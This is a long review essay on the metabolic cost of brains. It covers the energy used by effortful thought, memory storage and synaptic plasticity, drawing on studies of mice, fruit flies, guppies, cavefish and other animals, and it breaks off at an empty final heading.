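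Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka base their argument on how active the brain is at rest. When someone puts down a crossword, their mind wanders, other circuits take over, and the brain uses the energy anyway. Even hunger doesn't seem to quieten the brain much. In food-deprived mice, neurons in the visual cortex fired as many spikes as before and saved energy by controlling their resting voltage less strictly. Some spontaneous firing may even be necessary to keep neurons healthy, because it prevents toxic by-products of their metabolism from building up.

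That reply works well for the energy an animal could save by thinking less for a few hours. It works less well for the energy evolution could have saved, because selection can lower the brain's baseline firing rate over many generations, even though an individual can't choose to.

Raichle points out that the coordinated patterns of brain activity seen at rest continue during early sleep and under anaesthesia, so conscious thought, such as daydreaming, cannot be their main source. Jamadar and colleagues suggest that this constant background activity may keep the brain ready to respond, and that a much quieter brain would use less energy but start slowly when a task arrived. On this view, some of the brain's baseline energy use supports fast thinking later, which makes it difficult to assign to either rest or tasks.

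*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (2026), a review by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, estimates that 80% of the brain's energy maintains its baseline state and the remaining 20% goes to operations that fluctuate with demand. That 20% is 3.4 of the brain's 17 watts, four times the usual estimate of 5% for effortful thought. The two figures can both be right if a resting brain already spends most of the 3.4 watts on daydreaming and other undirected activity, so that starting a task mainly redirects that energy.

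Some kinds of thought use more energy than others. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite an experiment in which unpredictable images raised local oxygen use by around 10% compared with predictable ones. Learning a new skill also tends to use more energy than practising a familiar one, though the difference can disappear with training. Children's brains use almost 45% of the body's energy at around age five, probably because they are forming and then removing so many synapses. These cases show that an average over routine tasks can understate how much energy new ones use. But much of the energy used in learning seems to go into changing the brain's connections rather than running existing circuits for longer.

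A small amount of extra energy use could also matter to an animal close to starving. If eight hours of concentration uses 6 kilocalories, doing it every day would use about 2,100 kilocalories in a year, somewhat more than an adult's resting needs for one day. One more day's food could save a life in a famine. But an animal would gain that day only if it could think less without finding less food, and a hungry animal has more reason than usual to think about where food might be.

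Effortful thought could also use extra energy without making an animal eat noticeably more. Hunter-gatherers use about as much energy per day as office workers despite moving far more, apparently because their bodies use less energy elsewhere, possibly on immune defence and reproduction. An animal that offset the energy used for thought in this way could still have fewer descendants.

The clearest evidence that mental activity can be dangerous during a food shortage comes from insects. Forming long-term memories reduces their chances of surviving when food is scarce. Otto and colleagues report that starving fruit flies stop forming these energy-intensive memories, while their neurons represent food cues more precisely. It is unknown whether the same holds for animals that can let their bodies cool down and slow their neurons, such as reptiles. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka suggest that doing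 nothing might save these animals a good deal of energy.

### Why thinking feels costly

People try to avoid mental effort, which is odd if it uses almost no energy. Psychologists often study this with the N-back task, in which participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the one N places earlier. A larger N requires them to remember more letters and continually update them. People rate the task as more effortful as N rises, and choose easier versions when they can. According to Otto and colleagues, they will give up money and even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels.

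Later research has undermined the older theory that self-control uses up glucose and that mental fatigue is a sign of low supplies. Researchers could not replicate the finding that a sugary drink restores performance, as Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka recount, and the drops in glucose after mental work were much smaller than the amounts that supposedly helped. The broader finding that self-control wears out with use is also in doubt.

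Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. Some mental abilities, such as working memory, can serve only one or a few purposes at once. Using them to track letters means not using them to plan dinner or watch for danger. Because effort feels unpleasant, it encourages a person to switch when something better is available. This explains why a dull task can be tiring even though the brain uses no more energy on it.

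Otto and colleagues object that the theory does not obviously explain why a 3-back task feels worse than a 2-back task. If both prevent daydreaming, and daydreaming is worth the same in each case, both should feel equally costly. The theory can escape by assuming that an easier task leaves some capacity free:

opportunity cost = share of capacity in use × value of the best alternative

If the 2-back task takes 60% of a person's working memory and the 3-back task takes 90%, the harder task is 50% more demanding. But nobody has independently measured those shares, and the theory could fit almost any result if researchers had enough freedom to choose them. Otto and colleagues therefore consider the theory under-constrained.

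A related account explains why the brain has such bottlenecks. A brain could in principle have separate machinery for every task, but sharing machinery lets it apply what it learns from one task to another. However, two tasks that use the same neurons at the same time can interfere with each other, so the brain has to hold one back, and the effort reflects what it gives up by doing so. In support, Otto and colleagues cite findings that people dislike switching between tasks that share stimuli and responses, and that resisting distraction is among the parts of the N-back task for which they demand the most pay.

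Information theory offers a different measure of mental work, based on how far a person's expectations have to move. Let p(x) be the probability of each response before a stimulus appears and q(x) its probability afterwards. The cost in bits is then

information cost = Σ q(x) × log₂[q(x) / p(x)]

Choosing one of two equally likely responses takes 1 bit of information, and choosing one of eight takes 3. Habitual actions require little information because the person was already likely to choose them.

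The fourth approach, network control theory, models the brain as a set of connected regions and estimates how strong an input they need to reach a given pattern of activity. Some patterns are stable and easy to reach, while others need a large, precise input to reach or maintain. Researchers already associate the regions whose connections are best suited to producing these difficult patterns with deliberate control.

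Otto and colleagues note that the information and network accounts both trace effort back to metabolism. This fits poorly with measurements of the extra energy the brain uses during tasks. In the Tetris experiment, harder play barely changed the pattern of energy use, but difficulty strongly changes how effortful a task feels. Also, the "energy" in network control theory is a calculated measure of the input needed to steer a network, and nobody has shown that it rises with the brain's glucose use. Local energy use might still matter if the brain is very sensitive to it. Otto and colleagues also discuss the possibility that effort tracks perceived inefficiency, meaning little visible progress for the energy used. That could explain why people absorbed in a demanding activity often report little effort.

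The existing experiments do not show which of these theories is correct. Otto and colleagues trained simulated neural networks on the 1-back and 2-back tasks and measured the quantity that each of three accounts connects with effort: interference at the bottleneck, information cost, and the distance between patterns of activity. All three were greater for the 2-back task. People prefer a memory task that requires frequent updating to one that requires holding the same contents for longer, which slightly favors the bottleneck account. That account predicts this preference because holding something keeps shared machinery occupied, whereas a theory that ties effort to changes in belief would seem to predict the opposite.

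Fatigue may also have a chemical cause. Wiehler and colleagues (2022) found that prolonged mental work led to a build-up of glutamate in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for self-control, but not in the visual cortex. They proposed that fatigue comes from the difficulty of keeping glutamate below harmful levels. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka consider this compatible with their own view, because a brain can need time to clear a by-product even if producing it took little fuel.

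If opportunity cost or glutamate explains even part of mental effort, thinking for longer carries a penalty other than the need for more food. Extra steps seem to use little additional energy, but they increase this penalty, just as they increase the danger from an approaching predator. Information cost depends on how much a belief changes, not on how long the change takes, so it is no higher for a person who reaches a conclusion in an hour than for one who reaches the same conclusion in a minute.

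## What it costs to store and to change memories

An hour of thought can leave lasting changes in the brain, and those changes might use more energy than the thinking did. Neuroscientists believe the brain stores memories largely in the strengths of its synapses, meaning how much a spike in one neuron affects the next. This is why synapses are usually compared to a model's parameters. A synapse might use energy by existing, by changing its strength or by passing signals, and the amounts are very different.

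### Keeping synapses

The sending side of a synapse, the nerve terminal, holds hundreds of vesicles. Pulido and Ryan (2021), in *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden of nerve terminals*, measured how much energy a terminal uses while it is silent. They grew neurons from newborn rats in a dish and stopped them from firing with a nerve poison. They then replaced the glucose with a similar sugar that cells cannot burn, and used a light-emitting protein to track the ATP left in each terminal. At first it fell by 5.4% a minute. They calculated that a terminal holds about 3.5 million ATP molecules, so it was using

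3.5 million × 5.4% ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 3,100 molecules a second

The researchers blocked one pump at a time to find out what used the ATP. Blocking the sodium–potassium pump, which maintains the resting voltage, made no measurable difference. Blocking the pump that keeps vesicles acidic reduced the loss of ATP by 44%. Vesicles need this acidity to load their chemical messengers, but protons constantly leak out, apparently through the same transporter that loads glutamate, and the pump pushes them back in. When the researchers suppressed about 80% of the transporter, the loss of ATP fell by 31%, close to the 35% they had predicted.

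Vesicles leak protons whether or not the synapse is working. About a fifth of the terminals released nothing when the researchers stimulated the neuron, yet their vesicles leaked as fast as those in active terminals.

Menzikov and colleagues call resting vesicles a major source of basal energy use, which is true of a single terminal but less clearly true of the whole brain. A neuron in the rodent cortex has about 8,000 release sites. If each used 3,100 ATP molecules a second, together they would use 25 million a second, about 2% of the 1.19 billion in the neuron's upkeep budget. The comparison is rough because it applies measurements of young neurons in a dish to the adult cortex. The measured rate may also be too low, because the terminals may have made some ATP from leftover fuel. But it would have to be at least ten times too low for resting terminals to account for a large share of upkeep.

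The receiving side of most excitatory synapses is on a spine, a tiny bump on a dendrite with about 10,000 proteins packed beneath its membrane. *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* (Karbowski, 2019) puts the average half-life of these proteins at 3.67 days, so a memory that lasts for years has to survive many replacements of nearly everything that holds it. Replacing the proteins takes little energy. They contain about 10 million amino acids, and joining each one to the next takes 4 ATP, so replacement uses roughly 3,700 ATP a minute. Fast excitatory transmission at the same synapse uses 8.4 million ATP a minute, over 2,000 times as much.

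### Changing synapses

Researchers call a change in a synapse's strength *plasticity*. It begins when calcium enters the spine and activates enzymes, which attach phosphate groups to other proteins and so switch them on. Each attachment uses one ATP molecule, and a protein can gain and lose phosphates many times a minute. Karbowski assumed that 10% of the 10,000 proteins become highly active, each gaining a phosphate 300 times a minute at a single site. The others do so 0.15 times a minute at each of five sites. This gives

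10,000 × (0.9 × 0.15 × 5 + 0.1 × 300 × 1) ≈ 310,000 ATP a minute

With three highly active sites per protein instead of one, the result is about 910,000. After adding the smaller energy demands, Karbowski concluded that plasticity uses 4.0% to 11.2% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission, or about 1% to 9% of the cortex's total.

| Process at one synapse | ATP per minute | Compared with fast transmission |
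|---|---|---|
| Fast excitatory transmission | 8,400,000 | 100% |
| Attaching phosphates during plasticity | 310,000–910,000 | 4–11% |
| Resting nerve terminal, Pulido and Ryan | 186,000 | 2% |
| Moving receptors along the membrane | 8,200 | 0.1% |
| Rebuilding actin filaments | 8,100 | 0.1% |
| Replacing proteins | 3,700 | 0.04% |

The estimate for plasticity could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The rate of 300 a minute comes from a single protein, although an abundant one. If 30% of the proteins became highly active, plasticity would use 12% to 33% as much energy as transmission, and if all of them did so at every site, it would use nearly twice as much. A later model, in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, supports the lower range. In that model, plasticity in humans and macaques uses at most 1% to 10% of the energy used for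 electrical signalling, unless synapses are implausibly noisy.

Karbowski also simulated what happens after a synapse learns something. Its energy use jumped and soon returned to normal, while the memory faded much more slowly, so keeping the memory took almost no additional energy. Karbowski attributes the energy the synapse uses all the time to keeping its earlier memories. But in the simulation, this baseline hardly depended on how many states the synapse could be in, so it is at least as natural to attribute it to having a synapse at all.

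### Memory in starving flies

In experiments on whole animals, memory appears to take far more energy. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) trained fruit flies to associate an odour with a mechanical shock. Spaced training sessions produced long-term memories, which require new proteins. They then removed both food and water, as Alzforum reported, and the trained flies died about 20% sooner than the controls. They found no such effect for anaesthesia-resistant memory, a less durable kind that does not need new proteins.

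Flies that are already starving avoid this cost by no longer forming long-term memories of unpleasant events. Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, traced the change to two pairs of dopamine neurons. Slow waves of activity in these neurons enable the memories in well-fed flies but disappear in starved ones. Activating the neurons during training restored the memories. Li and van Rossum (2020) report in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* that this also shortened the starving flies' lives by 30%. Long-term memories of food, however, form only when flies are hungry. National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die* concludes that flies prioritise different kinds of memory depending on how hungry they are.

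Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, converted the lost lifetime into energy. A fly uses about 7 microwatts, and forming the memory shortened its life by about 4.5 hours:

7 microwatts × 4.5 hours ≈ 110 millijoules

The margin of error is almost as large as the estimate. A second method, based on how much extra sugar flies eat after learning, gave about 20 millijoules of ATP, but this number is even less certain because individual flies varied so much. Girard and colleagues settled on roughly 100 millijoules. They guessed that the memory contains about 10 bits, which works out to 10 millijoules per bit. A solid-state drive uses about 20 million times less energy to store a bit.

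It is hard to see how synapses could use 100 millijoules, which would run the entire fly for four hours. Girard and colleagues calculate, from Karbowski's work, that an hour of increased phosphate attachment takes 9 picojoules per synapse, or 9 nanojoules for 1,000 synapses. They describe this as three orders of magnitude too small, but by their own figures it is seven, since 100 millijoules is about 11 million times 9 nanojoules.

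The two lines of evidence also conflict on which step uses the most energy. In flies, the memory that needs new proteins is the one that takes substantial energy, but in Karbowski's figures, protein replacement is among the synaptic processes that use the least. Attaching phosphates uses the most energy in those figures, yet it is more typical of the early changes that seem to take almost no energy in flies. Similarly, an energy shortage in mammals blocks the late phase of synaptic strengthening but not the early phase.

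Much of the energy may therefore go to something other than changing synapses. Girard and colleagues suggest that the brain might replay the experience many times, or that training might alter the fly's behaviour or physiology in ways the control groups did not fully account for. Mery and Kawecki's flies also had no water, and the time a fly takes to die of thirst is a poor measure of its energy reserves. It would be useful to teach flies two associations instead of one. If the energy used doubled, changing synapses would probably account for most of it.

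The ability to learn may put an animal at a disadvantage even if it forms no particular memory. In *Learning ability and longevity*, flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives, though they withstood dehydration as well as other flies. Flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases in Drosophila larvae* cites reduced fecundity associated with learning ability in guppies and butterflies. These penalties matter to selection, but they need not come from energy use.

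### Learning with fewer changes

Even if each change to a synapse takes little energy, learning can require a great many of them. Li and van Rossum assumed that the energy is proportional to the size of each change, whether the synapse becomes stronger or weaker. If w is the strength of a synapse, then

energy used = Σ |w(now) − w(one step earlier)|, added up over all synapses and steps

minimum energy = Σ |w(end) − w(start)|, added up over all synapses

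A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two groups. When researchers trained one with a standard learning rule, learning each new pattern partly undid the changes made for earlier ones, so the strengths of its synapses moved back and forth. A perceptron with 1,000 synapses can learn at most about 2,000 random patterns, and learning 1,900 took about 900 times the minimum energy.

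Li and van Rossum propose that brains avoid this waste through "synaptic caching". In their model, each synapse has a temporary part, which takes little energy to change but fades, and a permanent part. Changes collect in the temporary part, where opposite changes cancel out, and become permanent only when they pass a threshold. If the temporary part never faded and needed no energy to maintain, learning would take only the minimum energy. The two parts resemble the two kinds of memory in flies, although *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* describes evidence that forming a long-term memory actively deletes the anaesthesia-resistant memory rather than building on it.

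Li and van Rossum also trained networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits, and found that learning took the least energy at an intermediate size. Networks that were barely big enough needed much more training, while very large ones had more synapses to change. A penalty on the energy used for learning would therefore count against networks that are too small as well as those that are too large.

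The amount of energy that caching saves depends on how the energy used relates to the size of a change, which remains unclear, as Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) note in *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity*. The advantage of caching probably does not depend on the exact relationship, since Li and van Rossum got similar results under several other assumptions.

*Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* starts from the hypothesis that biological learning rules are designed to save energy. In *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, whether forming long-term memories benefits an animal depends on its energy reserves. The alternative, anaesthesia-resistant memory, requires almost no energy but usually disappears within four days. Both of these later papers rely on the fly experiments for evidence that learning uses a lot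 of energy, so the doubts about those experiments apply to them as well.

### Recall and skill

To recall something, the brain passes signals through synapses that learning has already adjusted. No one seems to have directly measured the energy this takes, but it probably adds as little to the brain's ongoing energy use as other mental tasks do. Even visual stimulation raises ATP production in the visual cortex by only 12% to 17%, according to *Synapses*.

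Learning can change how much energy the brain uses for signaling by changing the strength of synapses, even if storing the information takes almost no energy. A stronger excitatory synapse lets in more sodium with each signal, so the receiving neuron uses more energy pumping it out, mostly as part of standing activity.

González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann (2017), in *A model for brain life history evolution*, assume that maintaining knowledge does take energy. Their model follows a female from birth as she divides energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, and finds the strategy that leaves the most offspring. Skills help her obtain food, and her brain spends a fixed share of its energy on them:

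energy for skills = (memory cost × skill level) + (learning cost × rate of learning)

Once she stops learning, the second term is zero and her skill level equals the energy for skills divided by the energy needed to maintain each unit of skill. Since an adult brain's energy use is proportional to its mass, a brain twice as large can maintain twice as much skill.

In this model, raising the energy needed to store memories favours a larger brain, because only more tissue can supply the extra energy. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a simple penalty. Beyond a certain point, though, the brain does not grow at all. Raising the energy needed for learning makes the brain and body shrink together, leaving their relative sizes about the same.

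The model predicts an adult brain of 1.02 or 1.53 kg, depending on how steeply skill improves foraging, compared with 1.31 kg in real women. This is only weak evidence that memory uses a lot of energy. González-Forero and colleagues estimated 13 of the model's parameters from human data, but they chose eight others by trial and error so that the predicted growth resembled real growth. Those eight included the energy needed for memory and the energy needed for learning.

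A synapse uses energy just by existing, so maintaining a skill takes at least the energy needed to maintain the synapses that hold it. But those synapses might use just as much energy if they held different information, or none. Pulido and Ryan's silent terminals are consistent with this, but the experiment compared synapses that did and did not release messengers, rather than synapses with and without a memory. To measure the energy needed to store the information itself, researchers would have to compare equal amounts of equally active tissue that store different amounts of information.

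## Whether selection charges for brain size

An organ can use a lot of energy without changing how many descendants an animal leaves. Where food is easy to find, an animal with a larger brain can eat more. Selection penalizes the extra energy use only if the food is hard or dangerous to get, or if the animal has to divert energy from growth, reproduction or reserves for a lean season.

Orangutans live close to that limit. Herculano-Houzel notes that they feed for four to five hours a day and still lose weight when fruit is scarce, because females then take in at most about 1,800 kilocalories a day. She estimates that the brain uses about 180 of those. A human ancestor with a brain that size would have needed another 180 kilocalories a day to double its neurons, and she suggests that cooking may have made this possible. Her estimates make it plausible that larger brains reduced survival in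 lean months, but researchers would need to compare animals with larger and smaller brains to show that they did.

### How energy use grows with the brain

Herculano-Houzel combined published rates of glucose use per gram for six species with her laboratory's neuron counts to find out how much energy additional neurons use. Glucose use is in micromoles per minute.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons | Glucose per gram | Glucose per billion neurons |
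|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 g | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 1.8 g | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 g | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.1 |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 149 g | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.4 |

Glucose use per gram of brain falls by about two thirds from mouse to human, but glucose use per neuron varies by a factor of only 1.4 and shows no trend with brain size. The brain's total glucose use therefore rises almost exactly in proportion to its number of neurons.

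Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, compared energy use with volume instead, and found that it rises more slowly than size:

energy use = constant × volume^0.86

By this rule, a brain twice as large uses about 1.8 times as much energy. The two results fit together because larger brains generally have fewer neurons per gram. In Herculano-Houzel's six species, the number of neurons grows as mass^0.884, and energy use grows as the number of neurons^0.988. Multiplying the exponents gives

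0.884 × 0.988 ≈ 0.873

This is the exponent she found for energy use against mass, and it lies within the margin of error of Karbowski's.

Karbowski and Herculano-Houzel disagree about whether a neuron in a larger brain uses more energy. Karbowski used older neuron counts and calculated that energy use per neuron in the cortex grows as cortex size raised to a power between 0.05 and 0.17. In a cortex 1,000 times larger, each neuron would then use 1.4 to 3.2 times as much. Herculano-Houzel replies that no single rule for neuron density holds across mammals. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, but average neuron size stays about the same across primates. Six species are too few to rule out a small trend, but on either account an additional neuron uses at least about as much energy in a large brain as in a small one.

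A cortical neuron uses far more energy than a cerebellar one, so doubling the number of neurons in a brain doubles its energy use only if the cortex and cerebellum keep the same shares of neurons, as they roughly do across mammals.

The scaling of energy use with brain size also suggests that synapses are less active in larger brains. Synapse density hardly changes with brain size, so the number of synapses grows in proportion to volume, but energy use grows more slowly. Karbowski calculated that energy use per synapse falls as volume^−0.15, so a synapse in a cortex 1,000 times larger uses only about a third as much. If synapses are otherwise similar, neurons in larger brains must fire less often or release neurotransmitter less reliably. This is inferred from energy use rather than from measurements of firing. If it is right, larger brains evolved partly through reduced activity at each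 synapse, so selection changed activity as well as size.

### Trade-offs with other organs

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*. Humans seemed to have about the same resting metabolism as other primates of their size, despite much larger brains, so some other organ had to use less energy. Aiello and Wheeler suggested the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is small in humans. A smaller gut requires richer food, so on this account the brain grew as the diet came to include more meat, tubers and cooked food.

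Comparisons between species give mixed results. Washington University in St. Louis' *Why big brains are rare* describes an analysis of 30 species of frogs and toads in which larger brains went with smaller guts. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found the same pattern in cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika. But Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) found no such trade-off across 100 species of mammals after accounting for body fat. More recent work also weakens Aiello and Wheeler's starting observation, because it found that humans have a much higher metabolic rate than the great apes.

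Such comparisons are also weak because a species with a rich diet might evolve a small gut and a large brain for unrelated reasons. Breeding experiments can avoid this problem by changing brain size deliberately and keeping the animals in the same conditions.

Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies descended from wild fish from a river in Trinidad. They set up three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs, and from each stock they bred one line for larger brains relative to body length and another for smaller brains. The large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons.

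A later experiment on the same lines tested whether the large-brained fish made up for their smaller guts. The large-brained fish digested food no more efficiently than small-brained fish and were no more eager to feed, and the large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. Selection acts on slower growth and fewer offspring, and these fish had both even in tanks with regular meals and no predators.

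The guppy experiment is the most direct evidence that larger brains reduce reproduction, but it doesn't isolate the energy used to maintain brain tissue. Genes that enlarge the brain might shrink the gut or reduce fertility by some route other than energy. The additional neurons also fire, so the experiment can't separate the effect of brain size from that of brain activity. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

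Her caution has a physiological basis. A fish's brain tissue uses about as much energy as a mammal's, but its whole-body metabolic rate is more than ten times lower. Enlarging a fish's brain may therefore take a greater share of its energy than a similar change would in a mammal.

Another experiment appears to contradict the guppy results. *The effects of laboratory housing and spatial enrichment on brain size* compared wild-caught mosquitofish, close relatives of guppies, and found no link between brain size and resting metabolic rate. The brain may account for too little of a mosquitofish's metabolism for a difference to show. But the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts the same result, since a fish that offsets a larger brain with a smaller gut has the same total metabolic rate. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the gut and offspring as well as metabolism.

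### Taking in more energy

Animals can also support a larger brain by obtaining more food. Kimberley Sukhum and Bruce Carlson studied this in mormyrids, African fish that produce weak electric discharges. In one species, the brain makes up 3% of body mass, compared with 2% to 2.5% in humans. Among the 30 species tested, those with the largest brains used the most oxygen. *Hypoxia Tolerant Species* adds that the small-brained lineages coped better when oxygen was scarce.

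This difference probably affects where the fish can live. According to Washington University in St. Louis, Carlson and Sukhum think the largest-brained species may need fast, oxygen-rich rivers, while smaller-brained relatives can also live in swamps. Carlson thinks animals can support a moderately larger brain by saving energy elsewhere, but must take in more energy overall to support a very large one. This would explain some of the disagreement over the gut. The elephantnose fish, the mormyrid with the 3% brain, seems to do both, because it also has a small stomach and intestine.

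Young animals have more trouble than adults meeting their brains' energy needs, because their brains use energy long before they have learned to find food well. Human children are an extreme case. Their brains' share of the body's resting energy use peaks at more than 60%, according to *From fossils to mind*. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, argue that large brains could evolve only where parents supplied their young with this energy, through eggs, pregnancy, milk or food.

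Growth patterns fit the idea. In mammals, the brain usually grows quickly until weaning and then slows sharply. In birds whose parents feed them in the nest, brain growth is complete by the time the young can fly, while birds that feed themselves from hatching end up with smaller brains for their size. In an analysis of 1,176 bird species, longer parental provisioning and larger brains evolved together. Mammal species in which fathers or other helpers carry or feed the young also tend to have larger brains. The link is stronger for fathers, perhaps because their help is more reliable.

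In the bird analysis, the links between brain size and group size, social bonds or ecological niche almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how long parents fed their young. Behaviour that directly affects the energy balance, such as long-distance migration, was still linked to brain size. This supports the idea that energy limits brain size. But van Schaik and colleagues acknowledge that provisioning and brain size probably influence each other, because a cleverer parent can also supply more food. Parents who feed their young for longer also protect them for longer and give them more time to learn.

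Larger-brained species tend to mature later and reproduce more slowly, so the evolution of brain size must have depended on whether better survival made up for these losses. Evidence from birds and mammals suggests that the limiting resource is a steady energy supply over months or years, which an animal needs to maintain its brain whether or not it is thinking hard.

### Animals that lose neural tissue

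If neural tissue is a burden, animals should lose it when it stops being useful. The Mexican cavefish has evolved blind populations in dark caves, and *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* estimates how much energy they save. In the sighted form, the eyes and the part of the brain that processes vision account for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish but 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain become smaller relative to the body as the fish grows.

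A saving of 5% to 15% is large, but the fish might have lost their eyes without any selection to save energy. In the dark, mutations that damage the eyes do no harm, so they can spread by chance. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* finds evidence, including several changes to their metabolism, that cavefish evolved under pressure to save energy. It also notes that Breder, who perhaps had more experience of these fish in caves than anyone, doubted that they were short of food. Conditions may have been different when the fish first colonized the caves.

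A cave-dwelling electric fish suggests that saving energy isn't always the reason cave fish lose their eyes. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that cave populations of *Eigenmannia* produce stronger electric fields on average than surface populations, though this may be partly because they are larger. Generating these fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. A fish that can sustain this probably has enough food, so the researchers think it lost its eyes mostly by chance. The example also shows that an activity can use as much energy as a major organ, and that animals will use that much energy on it when it is useful enough.

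Even where selection favoured losing the eyes, it removed the tissue and its constant signalling together, so the 5% to 15% energy saving comes from losing both.

Common shrews shrink their brains every winter and partly regrow them in spring, which may be a response to seasonal hunger. Baldoni and colleagues (2025) found that the brain shrinks by losing water, without losing cells. If neurons and their activity determine energy use, as Herculano-Houzel's comparison suggests, losing water alone would save little energy. The shrinking could still help if the cells also became less active or if a smaller head reduced the animal's energy needs. The shrinking is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for a penalty on the number of neurons.

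A simulation illustrates how scarcity could limit brain size. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved small neural networks that controlled agents looking for food on a grid. The colours that marked edible and poisonous food changed with the seasons. In one version, every agent lost the same amount of energy at each time step. In the other, the loss was proportional to the size of its network:

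energy lost per step = 0.01 × (network size ÷ starting size)

Seasons made no difference to network size when the loss was the same for networks of every size. When the loss was tied to size, networks evolved to be smaller in the environment with four seasons, where agents found less food. But the researchers chose the rule that penalized size, so the simulation cannot show that the rule holds in natural selection. Every agent also had exactly 100 steps, so none could think for longer before acting.

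### Selection on activity

Most of the evidence so far concerns brains that differ in size but run at roughly normal rates. Testing whether activity matters separately requires comparing tissue that differs in how active it is.

Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023), in *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, scanned 30 healthy people at rest in a combined PET-MRI scanner. They divided the cortex into about 12,000 small blocks and measured each block's glucose use and connectivity, meaning how closely its activity rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the cortex. More connected blocks used more glucose. Some blocks used more or less than expected from their connectivity, and the researchers treated this difference as a measure of the energy used for signalling.

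By this measure, signalling in the networks that link the frontal and parietal lobes, which support planning and control, used up to 67% more energy than signalling in sensory and movement networks. This is not a difference in total energy use per gram. The 67% seems to compare the two extremes of the unexplained part, which ranged from about 25% below the average glucose use to about 25% above it (1.25 ÷ 0.75 is 1.67).

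Regions that are much larger in humans than in chimpanzees tended to use more energy for signalling, but the correlation was only 0.30, so expansion accounts for about 9% of the variation in signalling energy between regions. The human brain as a whole used as much glucose per gram as expected for a mammal's brain of that size.

Castrillon and colleagues attribute the additional energy to neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, which adjust how readily neurons respond over longer periods. Regions where signalling used more energy had more of the relevant receptors, and the genes for those receptors were more active there. This overlap does not show that the receptors use the energy, though. The ranking of regions may also depend on the method. In *Network-specific metabolic cost of functional connectivity in the human brain*, Tüchler, Falb and colleagues (2026) measured how glucose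 use changes with connectivity within each network. Glucose use rose most steeply in the default mode network, less steeply in the network for sensation and movement, and least steeply in networks linking the frontal and temporal lobes.

Both analyses imply that the same amount of cortex can use different amounts of energy depending on what it does, but neither shows that selection penalized the difference. To find out whether it did, it helps to look at what an animal gives up when food is short.

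Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15% less. The researchers let the mice eat their fill before each recording so that the results would reflect long-term scarcity, not immediate hunger. They recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes.

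Excitatory currents at the synapses were 29% smaller in the food-restricted mice, so pumping the sodium back out took 29% less ATP. Imaging of ATP in the living cortex confirmed that the neurons used less energy. Yet they fired as often as before. Their membranes had become more responsive to a given current, and their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the spike threshold. These two changes had no net effect on the neurons' resting energy use, so the saving came from the synapses.

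The mice's vision became less precise as a result, because with the resting voltage closer to the threshold, small random fluctuations more often set off a spike. Neurons that normally respond to lines at a particular angle responded to a 32% wider range of angles, and the mice became worse at telling similar images apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone whose level falls as the body loses fat, restored the precision.

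Synaptic transmission uses about half of grey matter's energy, so a 29% cut would save roughly 14% of the total. If a person's whole cortex could save the same share, and the cortex uses half of the brain's 350 kilocalories a day, the saving would be about 25 kilocalories a day. This extrapolates a long way from one area of the mouse brain, but it shows that reducing activity could save far more energy than avoiding hard thought.

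These results qualify the claim, which van Schaik and colleagues repeat, that animals cannot reduce the brain's energy supply during starvation. Male mice reduced the brain's energy use, at least in the visual cortex, and a hormone that tracks body fat controlled the change. Such a mechanism would be hard to explain if the energy used for signalling had never mattered to survival. Starving fruit flies stop forming long-term memories, which appears to be a similar adjustment.

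The adjustment is not universal. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* found no significant change in ATP use or visual precision in food-restricted female mice, whose leptin did not fall significantly either. Females may save energy in other ways or need a longer shortage before the brain responds.

### Comparing size, activity and time

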